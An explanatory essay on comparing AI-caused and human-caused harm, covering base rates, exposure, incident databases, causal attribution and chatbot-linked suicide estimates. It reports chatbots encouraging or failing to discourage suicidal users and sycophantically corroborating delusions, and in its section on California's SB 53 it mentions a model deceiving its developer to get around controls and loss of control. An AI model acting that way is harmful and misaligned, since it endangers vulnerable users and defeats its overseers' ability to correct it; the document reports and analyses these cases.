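# Comparing harms caused by AI systems with harms caused by humans: counting, attribution, base rates and what the comparison shows about risk

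## What is being compared

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the harm AI systems have done with the harm humans do. The comparison comes up in disputes over driverless cars, chatbots and suicide, medical software, and fraud committed with AI tools. Some people conclude from it that AI is safer than the people whose work it takes over, some that AI is a new source of danger, and some that the worry is overblown.

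In its simplest form the comparison is a single remark: humans kill far more people than AI does. As a statement about deaths so far, the remark is almost certainly true, and by a wide margin. Hardly anyone makes it just to report a number, though. The speaker usually wants to draw a conclusion about how dangerous AI is, and could have any of four claims in mind:

- Human acts led to more deaths last year than AI systems did (a comparison of totals).
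- A human doing a given job does more harm per mile, per patient or per conversation than an AI system doing the same job (a comparison of rates).
- Fewer people die with AI systems in use than would die without them (a claim about added harm).
- AI systems will go on doing less harm than humans do (a claim about future risk).

The evidence for one of these can be overwhelming while the evidence for another is thin or points the other way.

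### Terms and formulas

In a hypothetical city, human drivers cover 5 billion miles in one year, and 50 people die in their crashes. In the same year, a fleet of driverless shuttles covers 50 million miles, and 2 people die in its crashes. The figures are not based on any real fleet.

- *Harm* is a loss to a person or group that an observer can identify, such as a death, an injury or stolen savings. Each of the two deaths in the shuttle crashes is a harm.
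- *AI-linked harm* is harm in which, by someone's report, an AI system played some part, whether or not it caused the harm. Both shuttle deaths are AI-linked, even if a drunk motorist turns out to have rammed one of the shuttles.
- An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred and an AI system was involved, though some databases also include near misses. A shuttle crash that injures six passengers is one incident and six harms.
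- A *hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as a braking fault that engineers find before a shuttle hits anyone.
- *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm. For the shuttles it is 50 million miles.
- A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs per unit of exposure in a stated population. The city's human drivers have a base rate of one death per 100 million miles.
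- A *reference class* is the group of cases that supplies the base rate. All the city's drivers are one possible class, and sober drivers in new cars are another, probably with a lower rate.
- The *human benchmark* is the human harm rate against which someone sets the AI system's rate. A critic of the shuttles might choose the rate of professional bus drivers.
- The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the AI system. The shuttles' passengers might have driven, taken the metro or stayed at home.
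- *Added harm* is harm with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it, and it is negative when AI prevents more harm than it causes. A shuttle service that kept many drunk people from driving home could have negative added harm despite its two deaths.

Two formulas do most of the work:

rate = harm / exposure

added harm = harm with AI − harm without AI

In the invented city, the shuttles killed fewer people than human drivers did, 2 against 50. But they killed more per mile, since 2 deaths in 50 million miles is a rate of 4 per 100 million, four times the human rate. The harm they added depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. If the passengers had driven the same 50 million miles at the ordinary human rate, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.5, so the shuttles added 1.5. If they had all taken a metro on which nobody died, the shuttles added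 2. A fleet that took over all 5 billion miles at the shuttles' present rate would kill 200 people a year, compared with 50 for human drivers, but that forecast rests on two crashes and on software that will probably have changed by then.

In real data, too, totals and rates can change by different amounts. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reports that crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025 and that the death rate had fallen by 21% since 2011. Using the same data, the road-safety organisation iRAP (2026) reports that the number of deaths fell by only 9%. Both figures are correct because the world's population grew over that period. Deaths per vehicle must have fallen even further, since the world's roads gained more than a billion motor vehicles over those years.

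For AI, the exposure is mostly unknown. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often use leads to harm. If the count doubles in a year, any of these could be the reason. They propose settling the question before counting, in the form "among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events per period?" The claim that humans kill more people than AI leaves these details unspecified. As an example of a specific question, they ask how many conversations per calendar year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, a US user who seeks its support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

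### Three kinds of involvement

An AI system can come into a harm in different ways, and the sensible human comparison changes with them.

Sometimes an AI system acts without a human making a decision in the moment, as when a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The obvious comparison is with a human driver on the same street. In other cases, a system such as a chatbot or diagnostic tool advises a person, who then acts. It makes more sense to compare how the doctor or chatbot user fares with and without the advice than to compare the software with a human, since a human is present either way. Finally, a person can use the system to do harm intentionally, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice to extract money from their relatives. The comparison is then between criminals with and without the tool.

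A finer classification exists, built from real cases. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked through more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on press reports, and then checked the resulting scheme against a random 200. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional:

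- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm;
- misuse, where only the user means harm;
- attacks on AI systems, where a cyberattack makes the system do the damage.

The unintentional mechanisms are failures of the AI itself, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is harm caused by deploying a system in a particular setting. Most of the intentional mechanisms are cases of a person using AI to do harm. The AI can fail whether it acts or advises, but a failure of oversight requires a human who was supposed to be watching.

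The boundaries are imprecise. Hoffmann grants that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness in between. Partial automation in cars also fits the threefold division poorly, because the car steers while the driver has a duty to supervise and take over. Such cases also involve more than one responsible party. The *developer* is the organisation that built the system, and the *operator* is the person or organisation that runs or uses it in the case at hand. If an insurance company uses an OpenAI language model for the customer-service chatbot on its website, OpenAI is the developer and the insurer is an operator.

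### Deaths that stand in both columns

Comparing deaths caused by AI with deaths caused by humans assumes that each death can be attributed to one or the other. This is more or less true when a driverless car hits someone and no other party is at fault. It isn't true when an AI system gives advice or is used as a tool, because a human also acted.

Hoffmann's test for AI harm is a direct link between what the system did and the harm. A case can pass this test even if a human decision came between the two. *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal and near-fatal cases in three public incident databases, includes many examples. About 15 entries concerned robotic weapons or other military uses of AI, and in almost all of them a human operator decided to attack. (Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine are possible exceptions.) Any death in such an attack is a killing by a human,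 and it is also AI-linked if AI helped find the target. Another entry involves ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and a police raid in which a teenager was killed. Two more are suicides that people suspected were driven by conversations with a chatbot.

Some incidents counted as AI harms may not have involved AI. Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, the great majority of them Teslas, but in many cases it is unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, was on. Several of the military robots were remotely controlled and used no AI.

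Official statistics on human-caused deaths classify deaths by kind, regardless of whether software played a part, so they can't be used to separate deaths caused by AI from deaths caused by humans. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in *Intentional Homicide* (2026), defines intentional homicide as one person unlawfully killing another with intent to kill or seriously injure. A murder planned with a chatbot's help meets this definition, so it is counted like any other homicide. A death that a driverless car causes by itself does not, because no person intended it, and it is presumably counted as a road death. The suicide of a chatbot user is counted with other suicides.

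Some deaths belong in both the AI and human counts, so subtracting the human deaths from all deaths doesn't give the number of AI deaths, and adding the two counts includes some people twice. The overlap is currently a few dozen disputed crashes, which barely affect the human total of 1.16 million but make up a large part of the AI total.

### The scale of human-caused death

Road crashes are the largest of the four causes usually included in the comparison. Suicide is second, with an estimated 727,000 deaths in 2021. Dawn's *More than one in every 100 deaths globally is due to suicide* (2025) reported this WHO estimate, and 2021 was then still the latest year with data. It is debatable whether suicides belong under "humans kill", but they matter here because people judge the chatbot cases against the background of suicides overall.

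The last worldwide homicide count that UNODC clearly stated is about 458,000 for 2021, a record at the time according to Arab News' *Killings hit record high in 2021 as post-lockdown stress grew* (2023). UN estimates in Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* (2026) put the number of women and girls among homicide victims in 2025 at 78,000, or 19% of the total, which implies roughly 410,000 victims in all. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people for 2024, which comes to about the same number in a world of some eight billion. The rate was 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean but 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, so the choice of region as reference class can change a human benchmark by a factor of about twenty.

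War and other organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), a release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. That includes at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine and about 76,500 in attacks on civilians, which the programme calls one-sided violence. The total for 2024 was 187,000, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026), so this category of human-caused deaths grew by almost a third in a year.

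Together, the four causes account for roughly 2.5 million deaths a year, or 1.8 million without the suicides. The figures come from different years, and some deaths may be counted twice, because the Uppsala programme counts fighting between drug cartels as organised violence while UNODC has a homicide category for organised crime. Sources can also disagree. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, a fall of 23%. Uppsala's figure for one-sided violence alone is twice as large and rose by more than 400%. The UN counts documented deaths, and its definitions differ from Uppsala's, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would think the numbers are firmer than they are.

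No official body appears to publish a comparable total for deaths caused by AI. The EU's AI Act requires some providers and deployers to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's frontier AI law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Neither requires the reports to be disclosed publicly. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

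The comparison is lopsided because the AI figure is a tally of cases that reached the news, drawn from press-based databases, while UNODC's homicide figure is an estimate for the whole world. Where a country has gaps in its data, UNODC interpolates or extrapolates, and where it has no data since 2000, UNODC generally applies the regional rate. Nobody does anything like this for AI. The AI tally will leave out some deaths in which AI played a part and include others in which it played none.

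### The order of the steps

A sound comparison requires several steps, and their order matters because each step changes the numbers used in the next. The two shuttle deaths can illustrate every step.

The first step, counting, gives two AI-linked deaths. The second is to test whether the AI caused them. Suppose that in one crash a speeding lorry hit a shuttle waiting at a red light. An ordinary car in the same spot would have fared no better, so that death is excluded and one remains. The 50 deaths on the human side need the same test, or the comparison will be biased in the shuttles' favour. Suppose that 40 of those remain after the test.

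The next step is to assign responsibility. If the operator ignored warnings from a faulty sensor before the remaining crash, the death still counts, but it is weaker evidence about the developer's software and stronger evidence about how the operator maintains its vehicles. The comparison then requires a measure of exposure and a benchmark. If exposure is measured in miles and the benchmark is all the city's drivers, the shuttles have 2 deaths per 100 million miles and the human drivers have 0.8.

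We can infer something only then, and in this case not much. At the human rate, there would be an average of 0.4 deaths in 50 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as safe as the human drivers would still have at least one death in about a third of years.

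## Counting harms linked to AI

In the shuttle example, the number of deaths was given. With real AI systems, someone has to find the cases first, and most of the public record comes from a few databases that rely on news reports. These databases vary in how they find cases and which ones they include, and the totals of the two best known differ by a factor of about ten.

### How an event becomes an entry

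The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit, relies on people to send in material. When Mengesha and colleagues looked in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new event. They distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is their short account of one event and has its own ID number. If twenty newspapers cover a crash, the database should have twenty reports under one incident ID, and a later lawsuit over the crash belongs under the same ID.

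*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it played a causal part, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. Editors don't judge whether the source is right. The database holds public allegations, which is why many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

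The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The monitor receives about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. The OECD does not verify the news stories.

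A third collection, AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository), accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm", so the collection can include a scandal in which nobody has yet been hurt.

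The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause and type of risk. It appears to use a tool that Simon Mylius built to reclassify entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the AIID's description, the tool uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise and classify each incident and then, in a separate step, to rate the severity of the harm. If the tracker takes its cases from the AIID, a trend that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

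### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) states that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the AI Incident Database, uses "incidents" rather than "accidents" or "malfunctions" because those words leave out intended harm, and rather than "hazards" because a hazard is not an event.

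The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event a hazard if such harm is only plausible.

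Atherton and McGregor treat an AI system as "implicated" in a harm unless the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause. Near harm requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't.

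As written, the OECD's rule is stricter than the AIID's about harm, which must have occurred, but looser about causation, since an indirect link is enough. However, language models apply the rule, and their labels don't always follow it. The table compares the labels of five entries from a mid-November 2026 copy of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* with the labels they would probably get under the AIID's rules.

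| News story | Label in the OECD monitor | Probable result under the AIID's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers in Greece imitated a daughter's voice, but her mother saw through it and lost no money | Incident | Incident, as near harm |
| Microsoft services, including its AI assistant, failed for over 12 hours; the company denied that AI was the cause | Incident | Not an incident, unless AI caused the failure and serious harm followed |
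| A start-up developing military robots failed to pay its staff | Hazard | Not an incident, since AI played no part in the harm |
| Respondents to a US Federal Reserve survey named AI as a top financial risk | Hazard | Not an incident, since there was no event |
| Diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons | Hazard | Not an incident, since there was no event |

The monitor's explanation for the Greek case refers to "harm or attempted harm", but the OECD's definition of an incident does not include attempts. The monitor's total also includes unpaid wages at a robotics company and a diplomatic meeting, so it is not a count of harms linked to AI.

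### The latest counts

The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it, so more than a third of its entries were hazards. The combined total on the OECD site rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,051 in mid-November, or roughly 33 entries a day.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is much smaller. It had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). In mid-November 2026, the highest incident ID on its home page was 1828. That ID only approximates the total, because editors retire some IDs when they merge duplicates.

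The database also publishes a quarterly summary of new entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new incident IDs for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 for February to April, and 148 for May to July. The last increase, of 36%, doesn't show a sharp rise in harm, because only about 56 of the 148 incidents are dated between May and July 2026, and two date from the start of 2020. About 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around its election and deliberately worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

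Press coverage doesn't always include that warning. TechRound, a trade site, cited the AIID's 346 cases for 2025 as evidence that recorded AI harm had "reached a new level". The word "recorded" is accurate, but the article also treated the count as a sign of growing exposure, which the AIID does not measure. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses each theme's share of coverage, which at least makes clear that the measure is of media attention.

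### What a raw count mixes together

The share of real harms that a data source records is its *ascertainment*. With this term, the three things that a raw count combines can go into one formula:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × ascertainment

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, and one in 100,000 leads to harm. That makes 1,000 harms. If 1% of them reach a database, it records 10. The next year, use doubles and the developer halves the risk per conversation, so there are again 1,000 harms. But journalists have become interested in the subject, and 3% of the harms now reach the database, which records 30. The recorded count has tripled, although the number of harms is the same and each conversation is half as risky.

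A database can hold a very small share of the harms linked to AI because each case has to get through several filters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and disclose that record to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to fit its definition. If half of the cases that reached each of these six filters got through, the database would hold one harm in 64.

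Some harms are also more likely than others to pass through the filters. A fatal crash involving a driverless car, with a regulator investigating, is very likely to end up in a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Deaths are probably easier to find than most harms, so a comparison limited to deaths suffers less from this bias, but it can still miss deaths in which nobody knew AI had played a part.

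Collection methods can also change. The OECD used older machine-learning techniques to identify incidents until November 2024, and it has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method. A long-term trend that mixes data from both methods could reflect the change of method.

Counts of harm are more informative when adjusted for the amount of use, as they are in aviation. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air-travel deaths since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles".

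### One incident or many

If one model harms a thousand people, it is not obvious whether to count one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure is a new incident each time.

The AIID's editors decide case by case what counts as one incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a coordinated campaign can be a single incident, and an episode within it can have its own entry if, for example, it has a separate victim or date. Editors should not create an entry for every post or transaction. These rules suit an archive whose users want to find and study cases, but they make the number of entries a poor guide to the number of victims. A Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people has one entry, as does the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord's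 automated moderation system. Two attempts to extract vet fees from Florida pet owners with AI-generated images of their missing dogs have separate entries.

Homicide statistics count victims, whereas a count of AI incidents may record an event with ten victims as one. Comparing the two requires the number of people harmed on both sides.

The OECD's monitor often counts the same event more than once. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. A suicide can therefore be counted when the family speaks to a newspaper, again when they sue, and again when the company settles.

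### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by defining the question first and then estimating harm and exposure separately. They call their question format SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Their main example concerns US users who turn to a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare 2024 with 2025 and count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

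The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, which can fall into any of four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a direct figure from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
- Tier 2 is an estimate that combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is to give no estimate at all, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

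Confidence in the result can't exceed confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases serve mainly as a lower bound, on the reasoning that the true harm can't be smaller than the recorded harm.

The self-harm case shows how unreliable that lower bound can be. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers. The other three were composite reports about many people or chatbots at once. Nearly the whole total came from two of these composite reports, an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed to promote self-harm and other harms, and a statement by OpenAI about how many of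 its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Taken at face value, the count rose at least 5,000-fold in a year. The 2025 figure isn't a true lower bound, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily had a harmful conversation.

The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

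For their main estimate they turned to data on use, in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot in a given week. They took ChatGPT's published user numbers, assumed that 18% of users were in the US, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which comes to about 51,000 people a week at the start of the period. Over a full year this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
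3. They multiplied by the share of bad responses, using results that OpenAI had published for its own models. They took this share to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
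| Harm per unit of exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these figures, the number of bad conversations rose while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability that the pattern was "mitigating" was 58.6%. The probability that the data were inconclusive about the trend was 31.6%, and the probability that the risk per conversation was rising along with use was 9.8%.

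The figure of 0.15% carries much of the weight, and it is easy to misread. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about this share of its weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With the roughly 850 million weekly users that ChatGPT had by December 2025, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. But the figure describes what users wrote. It doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them or gave them the idea, and some of them may have received good advice. (Whether chatbots cause suicides is a separate question, which needs different evidence.)

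Mengesha and colleagues apply this same share to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the rise in the number of users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure rose more than threefold.

The shares of bad responses are even less certain. OpenAI measured them on "challenging" conversations, and models probably do better on ordinary ones, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may well be too high. The 60% for 2024 was assumed rather than observed in that year's conversations. The evidence of improvement also comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If other companies' chatbots, which account for a little over a third of use, had not improved at all, the share of bad conversations in 2025 would have been about 43% instead of 33%, on otherwise similar inputs. That is still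 lower than in 2024. But the average could hide a worse trend among teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and are heavy users of companion apps such as Character.AI.

The method works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed ones go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify it for voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure, although the relevant number is how many people criminals targeted.

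### What companies have to report

Mandatory reports could in principle replace press coverage as a source, but the existing laws cover only a small part of AI-linked harm.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers the reporting of "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the definition, which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not include near misses. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within 2 days, a death within 10 days, and anything else within 15 days. A separate article covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it requires only the model's provider to report incidents, not the businesses that build services with the model.

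California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

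Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A chatbot user's suicide, a voice-clone scam or a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match would not normally fit any of California's four categories of reportable incident. But a model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The law reasonably aims to give early warning of catastrophes, but even a complete set of these reports would contain almost no information about how many people AI systems harm in an ordinary year. Driverless cars are an exception to the general lack of data because separate rules require companies to report crashes.

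### How the human side is counted

In countries with full death registration, a doctor or coroner certifies the cause of every death, including those caused by humans, whether or not the press reports it. Police open a file when there is a body and they suspect homicide, and statisticians can check the police figures against the death certificates. Coroners may still classify a suicide as an accident or leave the intent open, and many poorer countries register only some of their deaths. But statisticians have studied these gaps for decades and publish estimates that try to correct for them.

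The gap between these records and a tally of press reports matters more for some claims than for others. If the databases contained 500 AI-linked deaths but had missed 99 out of every 100, the true number would be 50,000. That is still far below the roughly 1.8 million people who die each year in road crashes, homicides and organised violence, so it would still be true that humans kill more people than AI does. But the same error would make a comparison of rates wrong, because an AI system that seemed ten times safer than a human would actually be ten times more dangerous.

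## Testing whether the AI caused the harm

Even a complete count of AI-linked deaths would include some that the AI did not cause. One such death in the shuttle example was easy to identify because a speeding lorry had hit a stationary vehicle. A suicide that follows months of conversation with a chatbot is much harder to classify, since the person may also have been ill or isolated for years.

In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre counts at least ten lawsuits by the end of 2025 over suicides and other harms to users of ChatGPT and the companion app Character.AI. He reports that seven of the ten users had died by suicide. These suits depend on whether a chatbot caused a particular death or other harm. Good evidence on that may not show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides, and vice versa.

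### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which the defendant's act was a cause of the death if the person would not have died but for (that is, without) that act. The test applies the idea of a counterfactual to a single case.

Whether a chatbot counts as the cause of a harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a woman died after talking to ChatGPT. She would also have died in a world without chatbots, but she would have lived if ChatGPT had persuaded her to ring her sister. ChatGPT made a difference to whether she died only in comparison with a better chatbot. Lawsuits over defective design tend to use that comparison, whereas added harm is measured against a world without chatbots. Her family could therefore have a reasonable claim against the developer even though her death adds nothing to the harm done by AI.

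The but-for test fails when there were two causes and each was enough by itself. Suppose a man in crisis tells a chatbot and an online forum on the same evening that he plans to kill himself. Both encourage him, and he does. He would have died even if only one of them had encouraged him, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused his death.

The law partly addresses this problem. California's courts, which are hearing many of the suits against OpenAI, ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It must normally still pass the but-for test, but the courts make an exception when independent causes were each sufficient to produce the harm.

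### Causes that act together

Most suicides have several causes, and a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976 helps in reasoning about them. In this model, a *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable, and each condition is a *component*. Different suicides can have different sufficient causes. If a death had only one sufficient cause, removing any of its components would have prevented the death.

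Suppose ten people died, and each death required both severe depression and encouragement from a chatbot. None of the ten would have died without the depression, so the fraction of deaths attributable to depression is 100%. The fraction attributable to the chatbot is also 100%, for the same reason. The two fractions correctly add up to 200%, because preventing either cause would have saved the same ten people.

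The shares of deaths linked to each cause can also add up to more than 100% when the causes vary from death to death. Suppose that 100 people died, 60 through a combination of depression and losing a job, 30 through depression and a chatbot's encouragement, and 10 for unrelated reasons. Depression then contributed to 90% of the deaths, job loss to 60% and the chatbot to 30%, which adds up to 180%.

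So if an AI system accounts for 30% of some group of deaths, it doesn't follow that humans account for the other 70%. Perhaps each of those 30 deaths also required a manager's decision to release the chatbot with too little testing. In that case human decisions were necessary for all 30. (Courts do divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, but those shares express a judgement about responsibility.)

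Some psychiatric accounts of chatbot harm describe several causes acting together. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with features of the chatbot, such as inventing facts and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* lists the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the patient's psychosis, but not as the primary cause. In Rothman's model, even a cause that isn't primary can be one without which the harm would not have occurred.

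### From relative risk to a fraction of cases

In real data nobody can see which set of causes led to each death. Researchers can at best compare rates. *Relative risk* (RR) is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among otherwise similar people without the exposure. It gives the *attributable fraction* among the exposed, which is the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

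attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 18 in 100,000 heavy chatbot users die by suicide each year, compared with 9 in 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk is 2. Nine of the 18 deaths are extra, so the attributable fraction is 50%.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction among the exposed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

Some American courts have used a relative risk of 2 as the threshold for showing that an exposure caused a particular person's harm. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it, so a court can reason that any one of them was probably such a case. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*,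 requiring evidence that Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts have declined to treat a doubling as a fixed threshold. Nobody appears to have published a relative risk for chatbots and suicide, so plaintiffs can't yet use this argument.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that the attributable fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused a given case, because it measures only the net excess. If 90 of a million users would have died by suicide in a year without the chatbot and 99 die with it, the relative risk is 1.1 and the attributable fraction is 9%. The chatbot may have caused nine deaths and prevented none. But the rates would be the same if it had talked 40 people out of suicide and led 49 others to it, in which case it caused 49 of the 99 deaths, or 49%.

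Yearly death counts can also miss deaths that a chatbot hastened. If a user who would have died in December dies in March because of a chatbot, that year's total is unchanged, although the user lost nine months of life. So even in an unbiased study, the attributable fraction is only a minimum for the average probability of causation. A court that requires a relative risk above 2 could therefore turn away plaintiffs whose claims are more likely true than false. The fraction is also an average over everyone exposed, so it may not apply to someone who confides in a chatbot for four hours a day.

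### The deaths to expect by coincidence

Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, we would expect about 72,000 of their users to die by suicide each year, based on 800 million users and an annual rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people.

Both inputs need updating. ChatGPT has 850 million weekly users, and the WHO counts 727,000 suicides a year worldwide, or about 9.2 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 78,000 users would be expected to die by suicide each year, or 1,500 a week. The rate includes children under 13, who make up more than a fifth of the world's population but almost never die by suicide and mostly don't use ChatGPT. Excluding them raises the rate to closer to 12 and the expected number to about 100,000 a year.

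OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made much the same calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson (Fortune, 2025). He started from roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week. (The WHO figure implies slightly under 14,000 suicides a week.) His point was that these people may have talked to ChatGPT and killed themselves anyway, and that OpenAI "probably didn't save their lives", not that the deaths were coincidences. He was comparing ChatGPT with a better chatbot. The calculation alone doesn't show whether there would have been more or fewer deaths without ChatGPT.

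The calculation's weak point is that ChatGPT users are not a random sample of humanity. A large share live in the United States, where the suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000, and people in distress may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot. But old men, who have some of the highest suicide rates, are probably underrepresented among users. The true number could easily differ from 78,000 by tens of thousands.

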